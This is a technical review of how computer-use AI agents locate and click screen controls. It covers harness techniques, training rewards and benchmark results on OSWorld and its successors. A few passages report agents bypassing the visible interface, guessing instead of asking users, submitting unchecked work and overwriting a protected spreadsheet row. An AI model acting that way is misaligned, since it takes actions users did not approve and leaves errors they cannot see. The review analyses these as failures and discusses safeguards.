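The planner can lower the risk by giving the visible label first, then the appearance and position, as in "the Apply button, immediately left of Reset, at the bottom of the Settings dialog". Appearance and position were also the most helpful details in Liu and colleagues' rewritten instructions. If a click fails, the planner can write a more detailed description and try again, as Agent S2 does, but that is too late if the first click pressed Reset.

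If the planner's instruction describes a control that isn't on the screen, a grounding model such as GTA1, which always returns a point, clicks something else.

Separating the planner from the grounding model makes click errors easier to classify. The log contains the planner's description of the target for every click, so a developer can see whether the planner chose the wrong control, described the right one badly, or described it well but received the wrong coordinates from the grounding model.

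### Keyboard shortcuts and larger targets

The keyboard can replace some clicks. Ctrl+S saves a document, and Tab moves between the fields of a form. Anthropic recommends keyboard shortcuts or Tab for very small targets, such as system tray icons and tiny checkboxes, and suggests asking for them in the prompt at steps where clicks tend to miss.

A keyboard shortcut works well if the model sends the right keys and the right window has keyboard focus. If the focus is elsewhere, the keys go to another control, and the harness still returns "OK", as it does for a bad click. Tab is riskier on a long form, because the model has to send the exact number of presses between two fields, and the highlight on the current field may be only a pixel or two wide. Pressing Space on the wrong checkbox changes a setting without an error message. Taking a screenshot after the Tab presses and before pressing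 Space adds a round but catches this mistake.

If the developer controls the display, making the targets larger is often simpler. Anthropic reports that even a modest increase in size has a disproportionate effect on reliability. As a rough illustration, the 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen is 5.3 pixels wide after the harness shrinks the screen to 1280 by 720. If the model's clicks scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction, about 39% would hit. With a checkbox 25% larger, 54% would hit, and at twice the size 85% would. The gain is small for targets already much larger than the scatter, such as a normal Save button.

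Enlarging the interface through browser zoom or display scaling on a customer's own computer also changes what the customer sees. Keyboard shortcuts work better there, at least in programs that have standard ones.

### Which method for which situation

Direct clicking, with zoom for small targets, is the sensible default for a model that already clicks well. The other methods are for cases where direct clicking fails.

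| Method | Suits | Needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered marks | Models that read well but point badly; small controls on uncluttered screens | A detector or another source of boxes | Missed controls, clutter, or a wrong number that presses a different control |
| Accessibility tree | Standard desktop programs and web pages; tiny or unlabelled icons | Software that exposes accurate names and positions | Missing or nameless entries, old positions, slow reads |
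| Planner and grounding model | A strong planner that clicks badly; cheap clicking at scale | A second model and precise descriptions | A description that fits two controls, or a click on a control that isn't there |
| Keyboard | Tiny targets; menus outside the screenshot; machines the developer can't reconfigure | Known shortcuts and the right focus | Keys go to the wrong control |
| Larger targets | Virtual displays and browsers under the developer's control | Permission to change zoom or scaling | Less fits on the screen, so the model scrolls more |

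## Training models to click better

Zooming, numbered marks and separate planners change only the harness around the model. Developers can also train the model itself, usually by adjusting a general multimodal model on examples of correct clicks. Most published experiments use open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

### Collecting screenshots with known targets

A training example consists of a screenshot, an instruction and the target box. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, adjusts the model so that the correct answer becomes more probable given the screenshot and instruction. The correct answer is usually the centre of the box, written as text.

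Training examples are easy to collect from web pages. A browser represents each page as a tree of elements, the document object model (DOM), so a program can load a page, take a screenshot and read each element's text and position. UGround's developers collected 773,000 web screenshots, according to the dataset comparison in *GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The weakness of web datasets is that they contain more controls with text than icons without it.

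Desktop programs have no common equivalent of the DOM. According to *WinSpot* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2025), developers build Windows programs with several frameworks that structure interfaces differently, and many of these programs expose no usable accessibility tree. Overlapping windows also make it unclear which controls a user could click. Someone therefore has to draw the boxes by hand, or a model has to guess them. GroundCUA, the only all-desktop dataset in the comparison by Xie, Tian and colleagues, has 55,000 screenshots.

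This imbalance probably affects what models learn. On Hui and colleagues' WinSpot benchmark, UGround hit 82.4% of targets in web applications and the Microsoft Store but only 27.2% in file management.

To make Windows training data, Hui and colleagues searched the web for screenshots of more than 700 popular programs and used a small model to discard bad images. A second model drew boxes around the icons, and GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. The training set has about 60,000 examples. For the WinSpot benchmark, people checked and corrected 5,000 pairs of instructions and positions, because models make mistakes when writing labels.

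*WinClick* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports that training raised the WinSpot score of Microsoft's Phi-3 Vision, a model with 4.2 billion parameters, from 5.9% to 56.2%. The same team built both WinSpot and the training set, so the model's rise from 4.3% to 45.6% on ScreenSpot's desktop icons is better evidence of a general improvement.

Other teams have found different ways around the shortage:

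- Chen, Zhou and colleagues, in *WinDOM*, used a copy of Windows 11 that runs as a web page, so they could read the boxes of 54,425 examples from the DOM.
- Xie, Tian and colleagues took about half of their examples from tutorial videos. A program looked for moments when part of the screen changed, GPT-5.5 described the action, and another model located the control in the frame before the change.
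- Feizi et al., in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, used GroundCUA, which experts recorded. They report leading results at 3 and 7 billion parameters with less than a tenth of the data of earlier work.

### Jedi's manufactured examples

In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) built Jedi, a dataset of 4 million mostly synthetic examples covering icons, components and whole layouts. They gathered icons from code repositories and websites, and extracted others from the files of installed programs. For components such as sliders and menus, a language model rewrote sample code from standard interface libraries (turning a slider into an air-conditioning control, for example), and the program that drew each component also recorded its exact position. For whole layouts, they exported templates from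 the design tool Figma, which include the designers' own boxes around interface elements, and added real screenshots with boxes from OmniParser-v2.

Training on Jedi raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 27.6% to 39.5%. Its accuracy on the benchmark's icons rose from 7.6% to 18.2%, so it still missed more than four in five. On OSWorld-G, its accuracy rose from 31.4% to 54.1%, but part of that gain may come from familiarity, because some of Jedi's real screenshots came from models' attempts at OSWorld tasks, as did the screenshots in OSWorld-G.

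When the researchers trained a smaller model on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, accuracy rose with no sign of levelling off. They also made over 2.6 million examples of impossible requests by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, but the trained model still declined only 4 of the 54 impossible requests in OSWorld-G.

Training data also covers some actions better than others. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that complex, rare interactions cause a disproportionate share of advanced models' task failures. They suspect this is mainly because models lack training data for these interactions.

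### Rewarding any click inside the box

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model one point per target. If the model answers (620, 410) for the Save button from the first section, the click works, but training still pushes the answer towards the centre at (640, 414). The method also scores the coordinates as text rather than by distance, so writing x = 641 or x = 740 instead of 640 counts as one wrong digit, although a click at 740 lands on Don't Save.

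Reinforcement learning scores the click instead. The model answers the same item several times, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better answers more probable. *GTA1* uses the simplest possible reward, which is point-in-box accuracy for one click:

r = 1 if x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max, otherwise r = 0.

The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

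A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model answers eight times and hits Save twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each hit gets A = +1.73 and each miss gets −0.58. Training pushes the model towards the hits and, more weakly, away from the misses. If all eight answers miss, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that item.

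*GTA1* reports that its 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 42.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, apparently its starting point. When Zhang and colleagues ran the released versions, both scored higher, and the gap was about 6 points instead of 8. GTA1's training set was small, with 70,528 pairs of screenshots and instructions according to *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reuses it.

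Extra rewards mostly lowered accuracy. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy was 46.9% when the researchers also rewarded the model for writing out its reasoning first, and 42.2% when they also rewarded it for predicting the target's whole box. The exception was ScreenSpot-V2, where the reasoning reward raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

A click outside the box sometimes works, like the one on the "First Name" label described earlier, but it gets no reward. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) tested whether this harms training, using small models and pages from Gitea, a program for hosting code. About a fifth of the training items (313 of 1,589) had another element that would do the same thing as the target. The paper compared the box reward with one based on what the click does, and concluded that the box reward's errors act as noise that averages out.

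### Rewarding clicks by their distance from the centre

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-G2*, object that the hit-or-miss reward treats a click one pixel outside the button like a click on the far side of the screen. They replace it with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve over the target. Their model predicts a box, and the centre of that box (x, y) is the click. If the target has its centre at (c_x, c_y), the reward for the point is

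R_point = exp(−½ · [((x − c_x) / σ_x)² + ((y − c_y) / σ_y)²]),

where σ_x is half the target's width and σ_y half its height. The Save button is 80 by 28 pixels, so σ_x = 40 and σ_y = 14. A second reward, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the predicted box overlaps the target when both are treated as Gaussian curves. The total is the sum of the two. The table assumes that the model predicts a box of the right size.

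| Click | Where it lands | GTA1's reward | R_point | GUI-G2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (640, 414) | Centre of Save | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (680, 414) | Middle of Save's right edge | 1 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| (680, 428) | Corner of Save | 1 | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| (640, 432) | 4 pixels below Save | 0 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| (740, 414) | Centre of Don't Save | 0 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

GTA1's reward gives the central click and the edge click the same score, while GUI-G2 scores the central one higher. This is useful because a model that aims for the centre has more room for error. But GUI-G2 also gives a click that misses the button by four pixels a higher reward than a click on its corner, which would have worked. A box drawn exactly around Don't Save earns a quarter of the maximum, although clicking there loses the user's document. Both problems arise because the reward measures distance and doesn't account for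 what is under the pointer.

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 examples. It scored 93.3% on ScreenSpot-V2 with their Gaussian reward and 87.4% with a hit-or-miss reward. This comparison overstates the Gaussian reward's advantage, because the hit-or-miss run ended below the 88.8% that their table lists for the model before training. By contrast, GTA1-7B reached 92.4% with a hit-or-miss reward.

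The starting models may explain the difference. GTA1 began with models that other developers had already trained on GUIs, so a group of answers would usually include some hits. Tang and colleagues began with a general model, so all the answers in a group would miss more often, which is when a graded reward helps most. No experiment described here tests both rewards on both kinds of starting model.

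SE-GUI, an earlier method, combines the two ideas by adding a closeness bonus to the hit-or-miss reward. Its exact formula is uncertain because *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that the published paper and the released code differ. Halfway to the maximum distance, the bonus is 0.25 in the paper and 0.75 in the code.

Xie, Tian and colleagues keep the hit-or-miss reward but add a training stage before it. In this stage, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher and receives the screenshot with the target box highlighted. The model being trained receives only the plain screenshot and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each digit of the click coordinates. Mistakes in the hundreds digit count three times as much as mistakes in the units digit because they move the click much further. The model can therefore learn even from items it always misses. After this stage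 and hit-or-miss training, their 8-billion-parameter model reached 63.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### Choosing image patches instead of writing digits

A model can also choose where to click without writing coordinates. *GUI-Actor* (2025) puts a special token in the model's answer in place of the coordinates. A small extra network compares this token with every image patch and gives each patch a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The patches with the most weight mark the click target.

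In training, every patch that overlaps the target box counts as correct. If k patches do, each has the target weight p = 1/k, and the loss is

L = Σ p · log(p / a), summed over those k patches.

The loss is zero when the model spreads its weight evenly over the patches the target touches and puts none elsewhere. With 28 by 28 pixel patches counted from the top left corner, the Save button touches eight patches, four across and two down, so each should get a weight of 1/8. The model no longer has to convert a position to digits, and training no longer favours one exact point.

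Patches introduce a new imprecision because many of them only partly cover the target. Of the eight patches that touch Save, only three have their centres inside it. A harness that clicked the centre of the best patch could therefore miss even when the patch was correct. Like GUI-Actor, *GUI-JEV* (2026) selects a patch, but it then picks one of 64 small cells inside that patch. In a 28-pixel patch, each cell would be 3.5 pixels wide.

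GUI-Actor can also check its candidates with a second, smaller model. A program draws a red circle at a candidate position, and the second model judges whether the circled position fits the instruction. The program checks up to 20 candidates in order and accepts the first one that passes a threshold.

GUI-Actor, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 44.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro without this check. That is 5 points more than Jedi's model with the same base, though the two teams also used different data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even with the new output format, GUI-Actor clicked a wrong element on 43.8% of ScreenSpot-Pro items, the highest rate of any model they compared.

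### Training against the distractors

Zhang and colleagues designed ConClick for cases where a model mistakes another control for the target. Ordinary training examples give the target's location but don't identify the control the model is likely to click by mistake. The researchers found such controls by running two existing models, GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B, on Click100K. If both models missed and clicked the same wrong element, that element became a candidate distractor. Two models can also agree because the label is wrong, so Gemini 3.5 Flash checked that the target fitted the instruction and the distractor didn't. This left 4,292 target-distractor pairs, to which the researchers added 4,292 ordinary examples.

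ConClick computes a score S for each region of the screen from the model's attention, the same signal ReClick uses to choose its crops. Training adds two losses to the usual coordinate loss.

The listwise loss compares the target with a set B, which contains the target, the known distractor and up to three other regions that the model currently scores highly:

L_list = −log( exp(S_target) / Σ exp(S_b) ), summed over every region b in B.

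This is small when the target has most of the total. The pairwise loss compares the target with the known distractor alone:

L_pair = log(1 + exp(m + S_distractor − S_target)), with m = 0.3.

Because of the margin m, the loss remains substantial until the target leads the distractor by clearly more than 0.3. The program adds the two losses, weighting the pairwise loss by one half.

In the settings dialog example, Apply is the target and Reset is the distractor. If the model scores Apply at 1.0, Reset at 1.2 and two other buttons at 0.2 and 0, L_list is 1.11 and L_pair is 0.97. If training raises Apply to 2.0 and lowers Reset to 0.5, the losses fall to 0.42 and 0.26. The trained model still outputs its click as coordinates, so training on the scores improves the click only indirectly.

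ConClick raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 54.7% to 66.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that show where the 11.3 points came from:

| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy | Items with a wrong-element click |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 33.8% |
| Coordinates only, random examples | 59.9% | 32.6% |
| Coordinates only, ConClick's examples | 62.4% | 32.3% |
| ConClick's examples and both new losses | 66.0% | 30.3% |

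Nearly half of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on 8,584 random examples. Differences in setup may explain part of that share, because the untrained model used a different prompt and gave pixel coordinates, while the trained versions used the 0 to 1000 grid. The two new losses added 3.6 points.

ConClick made the model more accurate overall, mostly by reducing misses that hit no detected element, which dropped from about 11% of items to under 4%. The wrong-element rate fell by only 3.5 points, and nine in ten of the remaining misses landed on another element.

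The losses also helped other models less. On ScreenSpot-Pro, they raised the score of InternVL3.5-8B by 0.9 points and that of a larger Qwen3-VL model by 1.0. Each gain is about 15 items and could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues tuned the main training recipe for Qwen3-VL-8B, so that model's larger gain may not carry over to others.

### What leading laboratories disclose

Anthropic taught its first computer-use model to count pixels and trained it on a few simple programs, but its account doesn't give the number of examples, the source of the target boxes or any reward formula. Xie, Deng and colleagues list the data and model behind OpenAI's Operator as unpublished, along with the data behind ByteDance's UI-TARS. Xie, Tian and colleagues name four newer model families trained on private data, including UI-TARS-2 and Alibaba's Mobile-Agent-v3.5.

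On ScreenSpot-V2, Operator hit 90.2% of text targets on desktop screens and 92.8% on web pages, but only 47.3% on phone screens. OpenAI probably trained it mainly on desktop and web screens, which would explain the gap, though the tall shape of phone screenshots could also have caused a scaling problem.

Operator also declined none of OSWorld-G's 54 impossible requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 21. Xie, Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models trained specifically for computer use. Training that rewards only hits could explain the pattern, since it gives models no incentive to decline, but so could a required answer format with no option to decline.

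Guesses about why the newest models score higher are weaker. GPT-6 Astra's ScreenSpot-Pro score is nearly 16 points above that of GPT-5.6 Sol, far more than chance would produce. Better click training, a larger model, more general image training or a sharper view of the screenshot could each have contributed. Claude's gains between versions are also hard to explain, because Anthropic raised the image limits at the same time. A model can even score high without new training. For example, *MHVF* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 87.9% with a method that crops the screenshot in stages.

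Private data isn't necessarily the advantage either. The 8-billion-parameter model that Xie, Tian and colleagues trained on data they are releasing beat Holo2-8B and Step-GUI-8B, whose developers used private data. To show how much click training contributes to a leading model, a laboratory would have to publish scores for two versions that differ only in that training, as Zhang and colleagues did for their small model.

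## How much clicks matter in whole tasks

A more accurate click helps a user only if it leads to a finished task. In 2024, most failed attempts at computer tasks included a bad click. By 2026, leading models completed most short tasks. Researchers who sorted the remaining failures blamed poor planning and poor checking far more often than inaccurate clicks.

### Bad clicks in failed runs

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop, where a script checks the final state of the machine. The best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while computer-science students who had never used the programs completed 72.36%. The researchers examined 550 failed runs and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, making them the most common fault. The figure doesn't show that the clicks caused the failures, since a run with a bad click may also have had a bad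 plan.

Another result in the same paper suggests how many of those failures better aim would have prevented. GPT-4V completed 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the accessibility tree, which gives the positions of most controls. Even with the tree, it failed about seven tasks in eight. Perfect aim might have helped somewhat more than the tree did, because the tree is very long and often incomplete.

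Image scaling may have caused some of the bad clicks. OSWorld's harness took screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels and used click coordinates on that scale, so a model that gave coordinates for a shrunken image would have missed its target.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of its OSWorld benchmark, after about ten people had spent two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback. Scores then rose quickly, according to *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by Yutori, a company with its own computer-use model. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 41.4% of tasks in July 2025, Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.9% in October, Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% in August. The highest score, 90.2%, belongs to Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also write and run code.

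Claude Fable 5 failed 14% of these tasks for all reasons combined, so bad clicks can't have caused more failures than that. Some of the 14% may not be real failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 OSWorld-Verified runs by other agents that the benchmark had marked as failed. In eight, the agent had completed the task in a way the scoring script didn't recognise, and in two the task was impossible.

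Those 57 runs were part of an audit of 150 failed runs, most of them on web tasks. Two AI judges reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed the 74 on which the judges disagreed and 30 others. For each of the 122 genuine failures, the reviewers looked for the earliest fault that made the run fail:

- In 48 runs (39.3%), the agent didn't check its work, stopped too early or ignored what the screen showed.
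- In 43 runs (35.2%), the plan was wrong.
- In 17 runs (13.9%), the agent carried out a sound plan badly. Nine of these were grounding errors, or 7.4% of all the failures.
- The other 14 runs didn't fit these groups, or the evidence didn't settle the cause.

The 7.4% share of failures attributed to grounding may be too low. The largest class of failures, with 36 runs, contains agents that repeated an action although it changed nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". That click may well have been accurate, but a model that kept clicking four pixels below a Save button would leave a similar record. If all 36 runs had started with a misplaced click, grounding would account for 45 of the 122 failures, or 37%. That assumption is extreme, but the 7.4% is also imprecise because the AI judges agreed only moderately on causes.

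### Professional software and everyday use

Grounding errors are more common in some settings than the audit suggests. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on materials science software, and the best completed 25% of the 100 GUI tasks. About 30% of the GUI runs the researchers inspected contained a grounding error, and in half of those the model corrected it. In one case, repeated misclicks opened 19 data grids.

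Knowledge of the software mattered as well. JADE, a program for analysing X-ray diffraction, starts with a dialog that prevents the user from loading a file. When the researchers removed the instructions that explained such quirks, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8 completed one of the 20 JADE tasks, down from five.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of everyday use in which eight blind people ran a computer-use program on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications, mostly Microsoft Office, and GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them. This figure covers only the tasks participants chose to delegate. They avoided sensitive tasks such as banking, and some stopped trying kinds of task that had repeatedly failed.

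GPT-5 made a grounding error in 24.6% of its 597 unsuccessful runs. The researchers' definition covers more than misplaced clicks, because the model received a list of the controls as well as a screenshot and could fail by naming a control that didn't exist. When asked to protect a document with a password, it gave the command's location as Word's Home tab instead of Review. Another 21.4% of the unsuccessful runs involved a command hidden behind a menu or dialog. GPT-5 could choose the ready-made "Narrow" margins, for example, but failed when the user wanted custom ones.

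The table adds the result for GPT-5.4-mini from the section on kinds of misses.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld* (GPT-4V and others) | Failed runs that contained an inaccurate click | over 75% of 550 |
| Choi and colleagues (GPT-5.4-mini) | OSWorld tasks that contained a grounding error | 27.5% |
| Kodandaram and colleagues (GPT-5) | Unsuccessful runs that contained a grounding error | 24.6% of 597 |
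| Wu and colleagues (several models) | Inspected GUI runs that contained a grounding error | about 30% |
| Dong and colleagues (several agents) | Genuine failures in which a grounding error came first | 7.4% of 122 |

The audit counted only the fault that decided each run, while the other studies counted every run with an error in it, so the drop from 75% to 7.4% doesn't mean that bad clicks became ten times rarer. Among the other studies, the share fell from over 75% to between 25% and 30%, although the tasks and definitions also differ.

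### Which steps advance a task

A count of faults in failed runs leaves out the misclicks in successful ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual steps instead. Its benchmark has 305 tasks, which need between three and four programs each on average. A task has about nine subgoals, which the model must finish in order.

For each step in the recorded runs, annotators marked which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step advanced it, and whether the step completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels. The researchers used the labels to choose an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored new runs by 14 models, six of which are in the table. The middle columns give the share of steps of each kind that advanced a subgoal. A task counts as completed if the model finished every subgoal that was possible.

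| Model | Clicks | Drags and moves | Keyboard | Scrolling | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 76.7% | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 93.8% | 77.7% | 67.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 75.7% | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 53.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 70.2% | 32.1% | 48.5 |
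| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 28.9% | 201.3 |

These shares depend on a judge's decision about whether each step helped, so they differ from point-in-box accuracy, which requires a target box. A model that opens the Format menu when the command is under Tools can click the exact middle of the menu it chose and still make no progress. A click on the label beside a checkbox can miss the box and still count, because it ticks the box. The models also face different clicks, because each one's earlier actions determine which screens it sees. A model that repeats a useless click adds another failure each time.

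Claude Opus 4.8 made progress with 92.5% of its clicks, up from 86.3% for Opus 4.7, and with 74.3% of its drags and moves, up from 41.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 specifically on pointer control. But it completed only about three more of the 305 tasks, well within the margin of error, while its average run was about a third shorter. Opus 4.7 probably found other ways to finish after a failed drag. Better pointer control may therefore have done more to save time and money than to increase the number of completed tasks, although the two models also differ in other ways.

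Bad clicks seriously handicap models at the lower end. MiniMax M3 often failed at basic operations, such as clicking the "x" that closes a window, and took about 200 steps per task. But good clicks alone aren't enough to complete tasks. Qwen 3.8's clicks made progress nearly as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet Qwen completed fewer than half as many tasks.

These shares depend on the judge's label for whether each step made progress, and the judge is much less reliable than people at assigning it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the annotators, the judge scored 74.7 on this label, compared with 94.1 for an independent human reviewer. It was much better at recognising completed subgoals, with 94.1% correct against the reviewer's 95.6%. A 50-point gap between two models' clicks is too large to be explained by the judge's errors, but a gap of three or four points could be.

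### Tasks that take hours

High scores on OSWorld come from short tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, reports that most tasks need fewer than ten actions and that the median is six. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails change what the claim should contain.

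Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time of release in June 2026, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The benchmark gives partial credit for checkpoints, an average of 27 per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of that credit.

The researchers conclude that basic GUI control wasn't the main obstacle. Models forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the budget and the approved vendors, but the model kept using the old ones. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on finding and fixing its own mistakes.

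Clicks also made up only 27.4% of all actions, close to the 24.7% for terminal commands. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and programming interfaces, which avoids most aiming problems but creates other kinds of problems. In the purchasing task, it edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

Some click errors in these tasks happen because the screen changes before the click, which can't occur on a fixed screenshot. On a travel website, an advertisement moved around the page while the model was deciding what to do. The model correctly located the button that would close it, but the button had moved by the time the harness clicked. A faster model might avoid this kind of error, but a sharper image wouldn't help. Six of the 108 tasks have screens that keep changing like this.

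### How small errors add up

If a model clicks correctly with probability p, and each click is independent of the others, the chance that n clicks all succeed is pⁿ. If the model makes an error on a share e of its clicks and repairs a share r of those errors, the chance that no error remains at the end is

(1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ.

| Actions | Accuracy per action | Errors repaired | Chance that no error remains |
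|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | none | 21% |
| 30 | 95% | half | 47% |
| 30 | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| 318 | 99% | none | 4% |
| 318 | 99.9% | none | 73% |

A model with 95% click accuracy, which would be excellent on ScreenSpot-Pro, would fail about four out of five 30-click tasks if it could not repair its errors. The last two rows treat all 318 actions in an average OSWorld 2.0 run as equally risky. If 27.4% of them are clicks, the run has about 87 clicks, and a model with 99% accuracy has a 42% chance that all of them hit their targets.

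The formula predicts real models' results poorly because clicks aren't independent. Errors cluster in particular programs and on particular targets. Suppose a model hits 75% of targets in one task out of five and every target in the other four, for an average accuracy of 95%. It would get through about 80% of its 30-click tasks without an error, while the formula gives 21%.

Clustering also makes errors harder to repair. A model that misses a tiny checkbox once is likely to miss it again in the same way, as the tests with eight repeated predictions showed. A second attempt therefore helps less than the formula implies. A wrong click can also change the screen and make the next click harder, as happened with the 19 open data grids.

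Most unhelpful steps do little harm. About 10% of Claude Opus 4.8's steps in OSWorld-Pro made no progress. If each of those had ruined the task, a run of 67 steps would have succeeded less than once in a thousand attempts, but the model completed 77.7% of the tasks. The model must have recovered from nearly all of these steps, or they did no damage.

According to Yutori, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks when limited to 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Fifteen steps should be enough for most tasks if nothing goes wrong, so much of the gain from a higher limit probably comes from exploring and trying again.

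Models fail long tasks more often, as the formula predicts. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But forgotten requirements add up as bad clicks do, so this decline is weak evidence about the effect of clicks in particular.

### What a wrong click can cost

The number of errors matters less than whether the user can undo them. A click on empty background usually adds one more round between the harness and the model, while one that opens the wrong menu adds two or three. Most misses by small open models landed on another control, and some controls have irreversible effects.

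Suppose a user asks a model to review an invoice in an accounting program that shows the buttons "Review" and "Pay now" side by side. The model writes that it will click Review but clicks Pay now, and the program sends the money. A benchmark would count this error the same as any other missed click.

A screenshot after each step is enough for the model to notice that it opened the wrong menu, but it comes too late to stop a mistaken payment. The model can also misread the screenshot. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) notes that the screenshot may be taken before the program has finished responding, and that a saved and an unsaved file may differ by one character in the title bar. The best of the leading models it tested put three shuffled screenshots from one recording in the right order 65.1% of the time.

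*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents in general and not only those that click, found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. This supports using a check that doesn't depend on the model that made the mistake. Dong and colleagues suggest a simple program that flags any action the model repeats while the screen stays the same. They haven't tested it, and slow-loading pages could cause false alarms. It also wouldn't flag a mistaken payment, because a payment changes the screen.

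Checking after every action may not be worthwhile in ordinary work. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks when it could bundle actions, at nearly five per round, and 18.5% when it took them one at a time. The difference is only about two tasks, but there is no sign that bundling hurt performance. A harness could allow bundles for routine steps and require a fresh screenshot before any click with lasting effects.

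For those clicks, the most useful check is for the model to ask the user first. The blind participants wanted this for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings. One told Kodandaram and colleagues, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Asking matters even more for people who can't see on the screen what the model has just done.

An instruction such as "ask before you pay" works if the model plans to pay, but in the invoice example it plans to click Review, so it has no reason to ask. To decide when to ask, the harness therefore has to check the control under the click point, not the one the model described. It can look up the control's name in the accessibility tree, or crop the area around the point and have a second model identify it. If the name is "Pay now", "Send" or "Delete", the harness pauses and shows the user what it is about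 to press. This fails if the program exposes no names and the second model misreads the button.

Checking clicks also can't catch what a model does without clicking. OSWorld 2.0 reports that GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 reviewed runs, for example by reading data directly through the browser. For payments, the safest arrangement is an account with permission to view invoices but not pay them, since it blocks a payment whether it comes from a misplaced click, a bad plan or a request sent without clicking.

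### Largely solved, or far from solved

The case that computer use is largely solved rests on OSWorld-Verified. Pillai and colleagues note that the best agents had passed 85% on it by July 2026, well above the 72.36% that people scored on the original benchmark. The people tested were students new to the programs, so an experienced user would probably score higher. In *OSWorld*, its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI adds that many of the tasks don't require a GUI and that success often depends on how the model interprets an ambiguous instruction. A high score therefore shows that a model can finish short jobs in common programs, whether or not it uses the GUI.

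Results of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 25% on materials-science software and 52.5% in blind users' daily work support the view that computer use is far from solved. These figures come from harder or more realistic tasks, but also from older models. Kodandaram and colleagues tested GPT-5, and Wu and colleagues tested no models newer than GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries, with a limit of 50 steps.

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% on partial credit and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% in September 2026. The top score in June was 54.8%. The leaderboard doesn't include the share of tasks each model finished, and partial credit is a poor guide to that. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were about five points apart on partial credit, but Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%.
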